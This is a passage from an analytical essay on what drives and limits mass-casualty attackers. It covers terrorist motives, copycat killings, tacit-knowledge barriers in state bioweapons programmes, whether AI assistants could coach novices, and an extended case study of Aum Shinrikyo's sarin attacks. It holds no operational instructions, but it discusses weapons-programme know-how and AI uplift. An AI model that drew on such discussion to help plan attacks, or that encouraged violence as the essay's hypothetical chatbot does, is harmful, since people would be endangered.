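Members of a terrorist group may not share its goals. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, tested the strategic model, which holds that terrorists are rational people who use violence for political ends. Abrahms accepted that they are rational but concluded that they use terrorism mainly to form "strong affective ties with fellow terrorists". On this view, people join terrorist groups for comradeship, as others join street gangs.

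Abrahms pointed to seven habits of terrorist groups that make little sense if their main aims are political. They attack civilians, although this rarely wins concessions. They neglect nonviolent alternatives, refuse compromises that would serve their cause, and keep changing their demands. They often leave attacks unclaimed, so the government does not know whose demands to meet. Many fight rivals that share their political programme, and they resist disbanding even after their cause has succeeded or plainly failed. Gwern's essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, which sides with Abrahms, cites research in which only 4 per cent of 648 groups obtained their demands.

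The evidence about individuals supports the same conclusion. According to Schneier's summary in *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*, recruits often cannot describe their group's political goals, and most already have a friend or relative in it. The great majority were socially isolated before they joined, typically unmarried young men or widows without work. In al-Qaeda, about 70 per cent joined with friends and 20 per cent with relatives, according to ICNL's *The Middle East*.

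This evidence is weaker than it looks. Joining with friends shows how people came into a group, but it may have little to do with why they wanted to join, since people also find jobs and churches through friends. A low success rate doesn't show what members hoped for either, since many new businesses fail even though their founders wanted to make money.

Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009), in *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, welcome Abrahms's criticism of the strategic model but argue that he "overreaches" in rejecting it. They think all seven habits can be strategic, given the relationship between a group's leaders and the people they lead. Kydd and Walter (2006) had already described strategies that would explain some of the habits. A group may attack civilians to provoke a government into brutal reprisals that drive people to the group's side. It may also use violence to wreck a peace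 deal that would benefit moderates, or to outdo a rival competing for the same supporters.

The two views are easier to reconcile if leaders and recruits want different things. Leaders could choose targets for political reasons, while most attackers take part because of their ties to one another. *Six Lessons of Suicide Bombers*, published in Contexts, similarly finds both a strategic and a social logic in suicide attacks.

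Neither view implies that many terrorists want mass death for its own sake. A strategist has reason to stop when more killing would damage the cause, and someone who joined for company has reason to avoid an attack that would destroy the group. But on Abrahms's account, people who joined for company might also help to kill thousands without ever having wanted to, because they would lose their friends if they refused.

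### Copying earlier killers

A person who wants to kill many people still has to choose a method. Amodei argues that imitation rather than technology caused the shift from serial killing to mass shootings, and calls the shift "a grotesque sort of fad". But the fall in serial killing could have a separate cause from the rise in mass shootings, such as better detection of serial killers.

Research on imitation supports part of the claim. Langman, in *Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers*, warns that two attacks close together in time need not be connected. Langman therefore studied the clearest cases, in which the killers acknowledged a role model or a desire for fame. Most did not seem to be learning methods from the people they admired. Imitation in these cases may spread the idea of becoming a famous killer more than it spreads a technique. Because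 Langman selected only such cases, the study cannot show how common imitation is among all mass killers. The criminologist Adam Lankford, who studied copycat shooters with Jason Silva, said there had previously been "almost no empirical research" on who is susceptible or what they copy, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals an alarming fact about copycat mass shooters*.

Influence can also last for many years. The Combating Terrorism Center's *True Crime Community* describes a school shooter whose manifesto contained pictures and short profiles of earlier killers, including one who attacked a Finnish school in 2007, more than a decade before. A study that looked only for attacks clustered within a few weeks would miss this kind of imitation.

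Simple attacks by Islamists help test Amodei's argument because the means were always available. In 2011 Kurzman believed that Taheri-Azar had been the first American Muslim to attempt a vehicle attack, and knew of only two possible imitators. By 2018 he estimated that low-skill Islamist attacks in Europe and North America were happening up to about once a month. The two figures cover different regions and kinds of attack, so they give only a rough measure of the change. Cars and knives were no easier to use than before, but ISIS had spent several years urging its followers to use them, and social media had extended its reach. The number of attacks can evidently rise when the means stay the same, although even one a month is very few for two continents.

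Organizations imitate one another more deliberately. According to FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), bin Laden remembered Hezbollah's 1983 bombing of an American barracks and sent men to learn from the group in the early 1990s. The method spread despite profound theological differences between Al-Qaeda and Hezbollah.

It is less clear whether people would imitate an attack that requires great skill. Aum Shinrikyo's release of nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 was famous around the world, yet no wave of similar attacks followed. People may have wanted to imitate it but lacked the ability, or hardly anyone may have wanted to because the method did not appeal to violent people. An AI assistant would make a much greater difference in the first case.

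### What could make the wish more common

Hafez and Mullins, in *The Radicalization Puzzle*, trace violent radicalization to a combination of grievances, personal networks, ideologies, and surroundings that support violence. More grievance alone would therefore probably add few attackers, as the small number of sympathisers who act also suggests. The danger is greater when aggrieved people adopt an ideology that holds a whole population guilty and find companions who approve of killing its members. Jenkins doubts that propaganda can turn unreceptive people into murderers from a distance, but thinks long exposure to hatred and images of violence may make violence less repugnant to them.

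Piazza's findings also suggest that a movement loses a reason to limit its killing when it loses its territory or popular support. Its moderate members may leave, and those who remain may adopt goals so broad that no community can hold them to account.

A widely admired attacker could also spread the wish for mass death. *Shootings and Social Contagion* (Tufekci) argues that mass shooters seek infamy "above almost everything" and that news organisations should deny them this by omitting their names and faces. If that is right, the first person to kill on a vast scale by a new method might inspire others who had never considered doing so.

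Admirers of killers now gather in online forums. According to *Role Models, Contagions, Copycats*, these forums can give an isolated person a "virtual peer group" in which an interest in mass murder seems normal. Most members are probably harmless, and CREST's *How Not to Make a Violent Copycat* criticises earlier studies for treating fascination with the Columbine school shooters as approval of the attack. But for the few who do want to kill, a forum differs from the communities that set limits on the IRA. Its members are scattered and often anonymous, so a massacre would not bring soldiers to their streets. They can offer an attacker admiration without having any reason of their own to urge restraint, and a chatbot that encouraged violence could do the same.

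## Skill that is learned from other people

Someone who wants to kill many people still has to know how, and people learn difficult skills largely from one another. In baking, for example, a recipe gives the quantities, oven temperature and baking time. This is explicit knowledge, which people can write down, copy and send anywhere. But a beginner working from the recipe may not know how the dough should feel when it is ready. A baker at the same table can press the dough, let the beginner press it and say "not yet". After some weeks the beginner can tell too, often without being able to explain how, and this ability is called tacit knowledge.

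Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons policy at George Mason University, argues that tacit knowledge is what weapons programmes have most often lacked. She draws on the sociologist Harry Collins, as Philip Egert explains in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), in which four reviewers discuss her work. Some tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people usually discover it and pass it on only through direct contact. The rest is too complex or unconscious to put into words, and passing it on takes a long collaboration.

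An example from physics involves both kinds. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes how physicists tested the quality of sapphire by hanging it from a greased thread. Soviet scientists reported results so high that Western colleagues suspected them of lying. After the Cold War, a visitor from the former Soviet Union showed a British laboratory how to grease the thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The method can be described in one sentence, but the British scientists needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

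The visitor had also shown them that the result was possible. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such demonstrations matter because people who have seen a method work will keep trying after repeated failures. If so, a teacher can give unskilled attackers some of the persistence that Amodei's critics expect them to lack.

### What decides whether knowledge spreads

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, describes the development of biological weapons as slow, expensive and usually disappointing. She explains this mainly by how well people in a programme learn from each other. Nobody in a large technical project knows everything, so a scientist with a problem has to find out who might solve it, reach that person, understand the answer and trust it. The scientist also has to be willing to admit that something has gone wrong.

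Factors inside a programme affect these steps. Its structure determines whether people work near one another and move between teams. Managers can reward openness or punish failure. People from different disciplines need a common technical language, and they share more with colleagues they trust.

Other factors come from outside the programme. Political leaders may support it steadily, neglect it or interfere in scientific decisions. Economic conditions and location affect whether work can continue uninterrupted. Foreign help is useful only if the recipients already know enough to apply it. She told Hear This Idea that Libya and Iraq both obtained equipment for their nuclear programmes that stayed in its crates because nobody there knew how to use it.

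Her evidence includes interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. One Soviet institute sent another about 400 pages of documentation and a sample of its work. The second institute tried for two years to reproduce the work and failed. It then brought in the original scientists, and even with their help it took three more years. Leading virologists at a new Soviet institute needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced colleagues. American scientists who started without such teachers told her they needed about two decades.

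These are recollections from people with reason to think their work was difficult. Yet when Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could do the same work, they tended to say it would be easy. They changed their minds when she asked them to go through it stage by stage. People who have tacit knowledge often don't know they have it, which would explain their first answer. Her questions may also have led them to the second.

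### Why secrecy harms learning

Almost everything that helps people learn from each other also makes a secret harder to keep. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in the journal article *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that a covert programme has to restrict the spread of knowledge among its own members. Its managers divide the work so that each person knows little about the rest. A scientist who is stuck may then not know that someone in another building has solved the same problem.

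Secrecy also leads leaders to choose staff they trust not to talk. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and in South Africa a dentist loyal to the programme's director came to run one of its facilities. An unqualified manager may add more secrecy to hide a lack of progress. Where failure brings punishment, as it did in the Soviet Union and Iraq, staff have a reason to fake results.

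This problem is worse for a plotter outside any state because, according to Kempkey and colleagues, every conversation with a mentor risks exposure. A lone actor avoids that risk by going without a mentor's help.

### Four state programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares the biological weapons programmes of four states and one terrorist group, Aum Shinrikyo, whose programme failed. She estimates that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion over sixty years and the United States about $700 million over twenty-seven. The Soviet programme also started about twenty years earlier, yet by the 1960s the two had achieved similar results.

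| Programme | Conditions inside | Conditions outside | Result, in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Scientists from leading universities, but weak coordination and repeated reorganization | Low political priority and unsteady support | Working weapons that disappointed the military |
| Soviet Union | Scattered institutes, rigid planning, secrecy and faked results | Large budgets and a strong scientific tradition, but constant political interference | Working weapons, but not the new generation it sought |
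| Iraq | Little relevant expertise, and loyalty valued over competence | Frequent and often violent political interference | No working weapon |
| South Africa | Loyal appointees, and a director who used the programme for personal gain | Almost no political or military control | No mass-casualty weapon |

Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, had hoped the book would contain a table of this sort. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the factors interact in ways too complex for one. That is a fair warning, but it also exposes a weakness in the theory, which has more factors than cases and so can explain almost any outcome after the event. For example, political control harmed the Iraqi programme, but the lack of it let the director of the South African programme plunder it. The two programmes that produced working weapons also belonged to the superpowers, so the comparison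 can't rule out that wealth and scientific strength explain most of the difference in results.

Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organization was as bad as the book maintains. He suggested that its size and fragmentation might have helped by giving scientists room to escape Moscow's control. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Soviet scientists had little autonomy, and that a few facility directors and politicians overcame the system's faults. If that is right, the programme's success depended partly on individuals whom the theory does not predict.

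Hymans also complained that the book never properly defines success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed to a footnote that defines an effective weapon as one able to cause mass casualties. The definition matters because a programme can fail by military standards and still be very dangerous. Armies want reliable, predictable weapons, but a terrorist may not care about either quality. Hymans noted that an accident at a Soviet facility in 1979 could have killed tens of thousands of people, when the programme was still years from meeting the book's definition of a finished weapon.

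It is uncertain how far the theory applies to terrorists. Egert observed that terrorist groups weigh a long project that may fail against simpler attacks, a choice the framework leaves out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepted that Aum had operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. Lone actors differ even more from the cases she studied. They don't have to deal with rival departments or fearful subordinates, but they have no colleagues to learn from.

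### Manuals and experience

Michael Kenney reached a similar conclusion about much simpler attacks in *Beyond the Internet* (2010). He distinguishes *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that a manual can convey, from *mētis*, practical skill that comes from experience and varies from place to place. Online manuals gave jihadists plenty of *techne* but very little *mētis*. Kenney thinks this is one likely reason al-Qaeda and similar groups made so little use of the internet for training.

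The argument draws on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, where Kenney interviewed militants, police officers and intelligence analysts. Kenney's summary of the research, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010), contrasts two British plots. Medical doctors carried out the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007, whereas petty criminals carried out the London transport bombings of 2005, in which 56 people died. The doctors had spent far longer in education, but not in the skills the attacks required. Their involvement also shows that a respected career does not restrain everyone. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, however, so the difference in outcome may owe as much to their teachers as to their experience of life in Britain.

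Familiarity with a society was itself a skill. Two veterans of jihad whom al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the September 2001 attacks struggled to rent a flat in California or learn English. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years. Most of the Madrid bombers of 2004 had settled in Spain or grown up there, and several had learned useful skills in the drug trade. The replacement pilots and the Madrid bombers had acquired their practical knowledge by living among other people.

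Kenney also found that plotters cannot become competent without practice, but practising gives neighbours and the police something to notice. Inexperienced plotters who avoid practice make more mistakes, which can also expose them.

### Why skill and ties may arrive together

If people learn difficult skills mainly by working alongside others who have them, learning will usually take years in a university, laboratory or company. During those years, trainees also form the kind of bonds Hirschi described, and their supervisors and colleagues come to know them well enough to notice a change. People would therefore tend to become more socially embedded as they gain skill, which would help explain the negative correlation Amodei suspects between ability and motive.

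The claim that learning in an institution makes people less willing to kill is an inference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kenney studied how people learn, and neither tested this claim.

The link might partly survive the end of a career, because tacit skill fades without practice. But the skill can fade slowly, while a scientist who leaves a laboratory loses daily contact with colleagues at once. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects that Soviet weapons scientists who stopped thirty years ago could recover their expertise more easily than a newcomer could acquire it. Skilled people who have lost their ties could therefore remain a concern for decades.

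After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their knowledge abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first agreed with this policy, but later concluded that at some institutes it also kept teams together and so preserved the collective expertise that made them dangerous.

Ties to an institution restrain people only if the institution disapproves of what they might do. The scientists in state weapons programmes had careers, and many had medical degrees, but their jobs gave them reasons to help build weapons, just as friendships in an extremist group can give its members reasons to take part in violence.

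Mass-casualty attacks are too rare to provide a direct test of the inference, but researchers could study a more common offence that requires technical skill, such as breaking into computer systems. They could compare people of similar ability who taught themselves with others who learned in institutions. If the inference is right, the self-taught should have weaker ties and offend more often, and offenders with formal training should more often be exposed by colleagues. Even that result could reflect the sort of person who enters a university. Researchers could help separate the effects of training and selection by following applicants whom a course had narrowly accepted or rejected.

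### Can an assistant coach?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier. Her interview with Hear This Idea dates from ChatGPT's early period, and some of her examples, such as invented quotations, reflect the systems of that time, but her main argument is more general. She says that the internet carries only explicit knowledge, and that a tool is useless to someone who cannot judge its output. She adds that new technology creates new problems, which take expertise to recognise and solve. She does not rule out that AI could help, but she wants analysts to estimate how much a technology would help a particular user instead of assuming that it changes everything. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, also argues that assessments of AI overrate explicit knowledge and underrate tacit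 knowledge.

The obvious reply is that an assistant, unlike a manual, can respond when someone gets stuck. The user can describe what went wrong, get a suggestion, try it and report back. Much of human teaching consists of such exchanges.

Collins's distinction helps show where this reply holds. An assistant could plausibly pass on knowledge that people can put into words but seldom write down, like the trick with the skin oil. It could not do the British scientists' year of practice for them, but neither could a human coach, so the question is how much faster people learn when they practise with an assistant's advice than when they practise alone. When asked about a system that could look at living cells and tell a novice whether they were healthy, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did not think a machine could capture that sort of judgement. But machines can learn from examples to make some judgements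 that nobody has put into words, so this part of her case looks weaker than her point about practice.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) think the barrier was never as reliable as she suggests. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they warn that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge may create false confidence. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success is evidence that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills without a career in the field. It is weaker evidence about biology, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument rests partly on how unpredictably living organisms behave. It also doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

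Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026) that "tacit knowledge" is an umbrella term for any know-how an experiment requires. They warn against relying on inexperience for security. The term is vague, because it covers both a skill that takes an afternoon to learn and one that takes ten years. Only the ten-year skill would keep a learner in an institution long enough to form a career there.

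A novice with an assistant may also fail because the advice is wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), found that this happened often in a 2025 trial and that newer models gave more accurate advice. Better models can correct that kind of failure even if some skills can still be learned only through practice.

An assistant could weaken the link between skill and ties even if it taught less well than a good apprenticeship. If it let people learn adequately at home, even slowly, they could gain some of the skill without the colleagues and careers that usually come with it.

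## Aum Shinrikyo and the role of organization

Aum Shinrikyo was the one terrorist group that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared with state weapons programmes. It began as a small yoga group in Tokyo and grew into a wealthy religious movement whose leaders tried for five years to kill large numbers of people. Its biological attacks seem to have harmed nobody. Its attacks with the nerve gas sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about twenty people and injured thousands.

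Some of the best evidence about the group comes from members who were awaiting execution. The Japanese police had concentrated on proving the sarin charges in court and paid less attention to how the group worked. In 2008 Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, began interviewing members in prison. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) report in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of the resulting study, that prison visits lasted an hour at most, that they could not record them, and that only two of the team spoke Japanese. The head of the biological programme would not talk to them. Their most helpful witness was Tomomasa Nakagawa, the leader's former personal doctor. They believed many of their informants were honest, but warned that these people had their own points of view and gaps in their memories.

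### From yoga classes to communes

Aum's founder, Shoko Asahara, was a partially sighted acupuncturist who came from a poor family and had failed to get into university. According to Shimazono's *In the Wake of Aum* (1995), he opened a yoga centre in Tokyo in February 1984 with about fifteen followers. A year later he began to claim supernatural powers and a mission to save the world. By 1987 the group had a religious doctrine and its final name.

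In 1986 Aum set up its first live-in community. Those who joined, known as renunciates, broke off contact with family and friends and gave the group everything they owned. The table combines Danzig and colleagues' figures for the 1980s with Shimazono's for 1995.

| Year | Members in Japan | Renunciates |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1,300 | 30 |
| 1988 | About 2,300 | 117 |
| 1989 | About 4,000 | 390 |
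| 1995 | About 10,000 | About 1,100 |

Three-quarters of the renunciates on a list that police found in 1995 were in their twenties or thirties.

Asahara taught that the world was heading for catastrophe and 30,000 spiritually advanced renunciates could prevent it. Aum never came close to that number, partly because its way of life was so harsh. Fair Observer's *Aum Shinrikyo's Spiritual Journey From Meditation to Mass Murder* (2015) argues that Asahara could not accept failure and blamed the public for rejecting the truth. Over the next few years, Aum went from trying to save everyone to trying to save only its members, and Asahara came to welcome the catastrophe.

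### The first deaths

In autumn 1988 a member named Terayuki Majima died during an ascetic exercise. Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion, and a scandal could have ruined its application. According to Danzig and colleagues, Asahara called the senior members together and asked for their opinions, but made it clear that he wanted to hide the death. Nobody objected, and they burned the body in secret.

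Shuji Taguchi, a close friend of Majima, had seen him die. When Taguchi decided in early 1989 to leave the group, Asahara feared that he would go to the police and ordered five senior men to kill him.

Aum committed its first murder to conceal an earlier crime, and Asahara adapted the group's doctrine afterwards to justify it. In a sermon that April, he gave a new meaning to *poa*, a ritual to help the dead towards a better rebirth. He taught that an enlightened person could kill someone to stop them from committing sins that would send them to hell. Shimazono nevertheless traces the violence to Aum's early beliefs, which included intense worship of the leader and a reading of Buddhism that excused violence as a means. The two accounts are compatible, since those beliefs may have made the new doctrine easier to accept.

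By then parents were complaining that Aum had taken their children. In October 1989 a magazine began a critical series about the group, and families formed an association, with the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto representing them. In November six of Asahara's followers killed Sakamoto, his wife and their one-year-old son. There was an Aum badge in the family's home, but police didn't visit the group until sixteen days after the murders, when Asahara and several of the killers had already left for Germany. The crime remained unsolved until members confessed in 1995.

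### From the election to the subway

Asahara also tried to gain power legally. Aum ran 25 candidates in the parliamentary election of February 1990 and spent about $7 million. Asahara won 1,783 votes out of roughly 500,000, and no Aum candidate was elected.

*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a summary of the Danzig research by Bleek, who worked on its early stages, identifies the election defeat as the apparent trigger for Aum's attempt to bring about the apocalypse. But Danzig and colleagues found that Asahara had already told a senior follower to prepare to turn Aum into a military organization, and had decided in advance that losing would be a divine sign to go ahead with destruction. On that account, Asahara already wanted destruction before the election, and the defeat removed an alternative to it.

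The campaign also took renunciates out of the communes, and many of them left Aum after seeing ordinary life again. These departures are some of the clearest evidence that the renunciates' commitment depended on isolation.

Aum's first biological attacks, in spring 1990, failed so completely that nobody outside the group noticed them. It tried again in 1993 without success. In 1994, it released sarin in Matsumoto, targeting judges hearing a case that involved Aum. In March 1995, when Asahara expected a police raid, members released sarin on five subway trains serving the government district. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, this was more likely an attempt to disrupt the police than the opening of a final war. If so, both attacks that killed bystanders were meant to serve the group's immediate interests, although the group had taught the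 attackers that the deaths of strangers did not matter.

Accounts of these attacks give different death tolls. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives twenty for the two combined, which matches the usual figures of seven for Matsumoto and thirteen for Tokyo. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives twelve for Tokyo, the figure in most early reports. Totals can rise when a victim dies years later or when officials attribute another death to the gas. An eighth victim of the Matsumoto attack died in 2008 after fourteen years in a coma.

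Counts of the injured differ even more. About 6,000 people sought medical help after the subway attack, but a glossary published with Bleek's report lists 1,039 as injured. The larger figure probably includes many people with slight symptoms or none.

### Why educated people joined

Many of Aum's leaders had the sort of career that Amodei expects to deter people from mass-casualty attacks. Hideo Murai, who oversaw much of the weapons work, had been a researcher at a large steel company. Ikuo Hayashi, one of the subway attackers, was a senior heart specialist. Fumihiro Joyu, who became Aum's spokesman, had left Japan's space agency after a month to become a renunciate.

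They gave up these careers before they committed any crime, often because they found no meaning in them. *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant* (2015), by a journalist who attended many of the trials, quotes a man later sentenced to death who had "hated the idea of leading an ordinary life". Another recruit, a physics graduate, turned down an offer from a leading company six years before he released sarin on the subway. Asahara had asked him who would save the world if young people like him did not.

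In Hirschi's terms, these recruits had excellent prospects but a weak commitment to a conventional future. Someone who looked only at their qualifications would have overestimated how much they felt they had to lose.

Renunciation then weakened the other bonds. Members cut their attachments to family and friends. Chores and religious exercises filled their days and left little time for sleep, and members received no outside news. They learned to treat Asahara's instructions as correct even when these conflicted with ordinary morality. They also formed new attachments to one another. One former member whom Fair Observer profiled had felt closer to some of the men later condemned to death than to his own family.

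Disciples who had left careers to join Aum also remained ambitious. Asahara awarded spiritual ranks, and some of the men who planned the lawyer's murder were reportedly eager to take part because it would help them rise. The World Religions and Spirituality Project describes rivalry among senior disciples, who suggested victims to win Asahara's favour.

Some families tried hard to get their children back. In 1991, when the parents of Masami Tsuchiya, a chemistry graduate, learned that he had stopped attending university, they confined him at home. He escaped by the end of the summer, took refuge with Aum and became a central figure in its chemical programme. His parents had noticed the danger, but Aum had more influence over him than they did.

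### Obedience, shared guilt and the danger of leaving

Bleek estimates that roughly a dozen members personally carried out assassinations and attacks, about 1 in 100 renunciates and 1 in 800 Japanese members. Others helped, often without knowing the purpose of their work, and prosecutors eventually indicted 192 people. Many members, including some senior ones, seem not to have known the extent of the weapons programmes.

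Toshihiro Ouchi, who had helped kill Taguchi, explained at his own trial why members of the inner circle obeyed. Asahara always assigned a crime to several people at once. They watched one another, so refusing meant defying the group openly, and each assumed that someone else would object if something was wrong.

Nakagawa's experience shows what could happen when a participant had doubts. He later recalled feeling elated when Asahara chose him to help kill the lawyer, because it confirmed his spiritual progress. After the murders he became nervous and depressed. Asahara had him shut for a month in a cell barely large enough to lie down in, where recordings of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told the researchers that this had built up his trust in Asahara. When they asked whether he had regretted any of the later violence, he said that unfortunately he had not.

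Danzig told VICE he thought Nakagawa felt remorse about the subway attack after prison brought him back into contact with a larger society. *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant* describes a similar change in many other defendants. People on trial for their lives have good reason to express regret, but if the change was real, the group had suppressed these members' moral objections without destroying them.

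Bleek argues that each crime made the next one easier and made leaving harder, because members had implicated themselves. This fits the leaders, who went from hiding a body to killing a witness and then a family. It fits the subway attackers less well, since four of the five had never killed before. Belief and obedience seem to have been enough for them, although they were acting for leaders with a long history of murder.

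Leaving was dangerous even for members who had done nothing illegal. Aum taught that people living in the outside world would spend ages in hell, and it kidnapped some members who fled. Kazuaki Okazaki, one of the lawyer's killers, ran away with about $1.5 million. He knew enough to destroy the group, so he was able to bargain with Asahara for part of the money in return for his silence. His part in the murder kept him from going to the police at that time, even though he was no longer loyal to Aum.

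Journalists and lawyers have often attributed the behaviour of Aum's members to mind control. Fair Observer objects that many people who tried Aum soon left, and that those who stayed sincerely believed in its mission. Disciples also encouraged the doctrine of *poa*, which gave them power over other people's lives. The objection is persuasive about why people joined, but less so about why they stayed, because Aum restricted members' choices through confinement, lack of sleep and threats. Between 80 and 90 per cent of members left after the arrests of 1995, which suggests that most could still choose for themselves once the group could no longer threaten them.

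### The four barriers in Aum

Aum had the money it needed. Estimates of its wealth range from $300 million to more than $1 billion, and it spent millions on weapons. It also had science graduates, secluded property and legal protection as a religion.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological and chemical programmes answered to the same leader and shared the same beliefs and source of funds, and the people in both had cut their ties to the outside world. Only the chemical programme killed anyone, so ideology and social ties cannot explain why the biological programme failed. Danzig et al. and Bleek mainly blame a lack of hands-on skill and poor management. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of either factor, because different people ran the two programmes and the tasks were different.

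Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme shows that a degree is a poor measure of ability. Its head had studied at a leading university but lacked tacit knowledge of the work. Bleek thinks the programme had so many faults that correcting any one of them would probably not have made it succeed.

Organization both helped and harmed Aum. Asahara could start and fund a programme without persuading anyone outside a small circle. But Danzig and colleagues found that the people with authority over the programmes were badly placed to judge them. According to Global Security Newswire, leaders also exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found much the same faults in Iraq and the Soviet Union.

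The group still kept going through years of failures and accidents. Danzig and colleagues therefore read its failures as a warning that persistent terrorists can eventually succeed. Nakagawa believed that Aum could have produced sarin on a large scale within a few more years. That estimate deserves some doubt, since former weapons scientists also told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first that such work would be easy. But according to the patience objection, unskilled attackers will lack persistence, and Aum's members had one another, a daily routine and a leader who would not let them give up.

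Ideology is harder to assess because the wish to kill on a large scale may have begun with one man. The journalist Shoko Egawa, who covered Aum from its early years, attributes its crimes to Asahara's whims, according to The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says* (2003). The rivalry among disciples suggests that they played a larger part than she allows. Even if Egawa is right, the case is a problem for estimates that multiply the number of willing people by the share who are able. Asahara had poor eyesight and no scientific training and could not have carried out the attacks alone, but Aum gave him able followers who had not wanted to kill anyone when they joined.

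Social ties failed to prevent the attacks, although parents, journalists and neighbours complained about Aum. In 1993 people living near one of its buildings reported a foul smell, and police took samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack. Laws protecting religious organizations made officials more cautious, and Danzig and colleagues call the police response lax.

Even so, police attention disrupted the weapons programmes. When police arrested three Aum leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, they did not know about the group's weapons facilities, but Aum feared a raid and dismantled them. An investigation into an unrelated crime could therefore delay an attack.

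### Secrecy against control

Aum kept its weapons work among a few leaders and so lost access to useful skills, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect of a covert programme. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) argues that all terrorist groups also face a trade-off between security and control. Leaders have to delegate work to people who may disagree with them or steal from them. To control them, leaders must send instructions, demand reports and punish disobedience, and each of these can expose the group.

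Shapiro's simplest model has one leader and one operative. The leader knows which action, θ, would best serve the cause. The operative does not know θ and would prefer a different action, θ − d, where d measures their disagreement. A message from the leader about θ would help the operative choose, but it would also make the government more likely to discover the plan. A large d makes communication less useful, because the operative may suspect the leader of misrepresenting θ and ignore the message.

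Disagreement is common in these groups, and Shapiro traces it to underground life. People recruited for their skill at violence often want more of it than their leaders do. Operatives and leaders also receive different information about the political effects of an attack. Small, isolated cells can come to value action for its own sake.

Aum reduced the disagreement by having its most devoted leaders carry out attacks themselves. Shapiro lists it among the groups that kept ordinary paperwork, and in 1994 it organized itself into ministries like a government's. Its worst information problem was that Asahara knew less than his subordinates about whether the weapons worked, and they had reasons to mislead him. In the model, by contrast, the leader knows more than the operative. Isolation also affected Aum's whole hierarchy, so the cell had no more moderate leaders above it to restrain it.

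According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015) of *The terrorist's dilemma* (Shapiro, 2013), Shapiro believes that the need for secrecy normally keeps terrorist groups from operating effectively. He treats al-Qaeda before September 2001 as an exception because it had a haven in Afghanistan. Aum's legal status may have given it a partial haven in Japan, where it could own land, raise money and recruit in public while hiding only its crimes. A group without that protection would have to hide much more.

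### Does isolation predict violence?

Many religious communities withdraw from the world, as Aum did, but harm nobody. *Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (Taylor and Struve, 2012), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compared 52 movements active since the Second World War, eight of which had been violent. It scored every movement from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, five of which appear below.

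| Characteristic | Average for 8 violent movements | Average for 44 nonviolent movements |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 3.63 | 0.75 |
| Strict rules and high commitment | 3.88 | 0.93 |
| Apocalyptic teaching | 3.75 | 0.82 |
| Charismatic leader | 4.25 | 2.05 |
| Pressure from the state | 1.75 | 0.93 |

All these differences except the last were statistically significant. Taylor and Struve then grouped movements by similarity. All eight violent movements fell into one cluster, but so did seven nonviolent ones. In that cluster, 53 per cent of movements had been violent, compared with 15 per cent of the whole sample.

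Isolation was much less useful for distinguishing violent movements from otherwise similar nonviolent ones. In a second version of the analysis, six of the cluster's seven violent movements were isolated, but so were four of its six nonviolent ones.

Even these results probably overstate what an observer could predict. Taylor and Struve admit that the scoring was subjective, and when they assigned the scores, they already knew which movements had become violent. One of the ten characteristics was a dramatic final confrontation, which they defined partly by violence, so the scores depended partly on the outcome they were meant to predict. They also chose the cut-off for similarity after trying several.

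The eight groups counted as violent include the People's Temple, most of whose victims were its own members, and the Branch Davidians, who died in a confrontation with the American authorities. Isolation may therefore make a group more dangerous to its members without making it likely to attack strangers. Isolation can also result from conflict, as when Aum withdrew further after its neighbours and the press turned against it.

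### What one case cannot show

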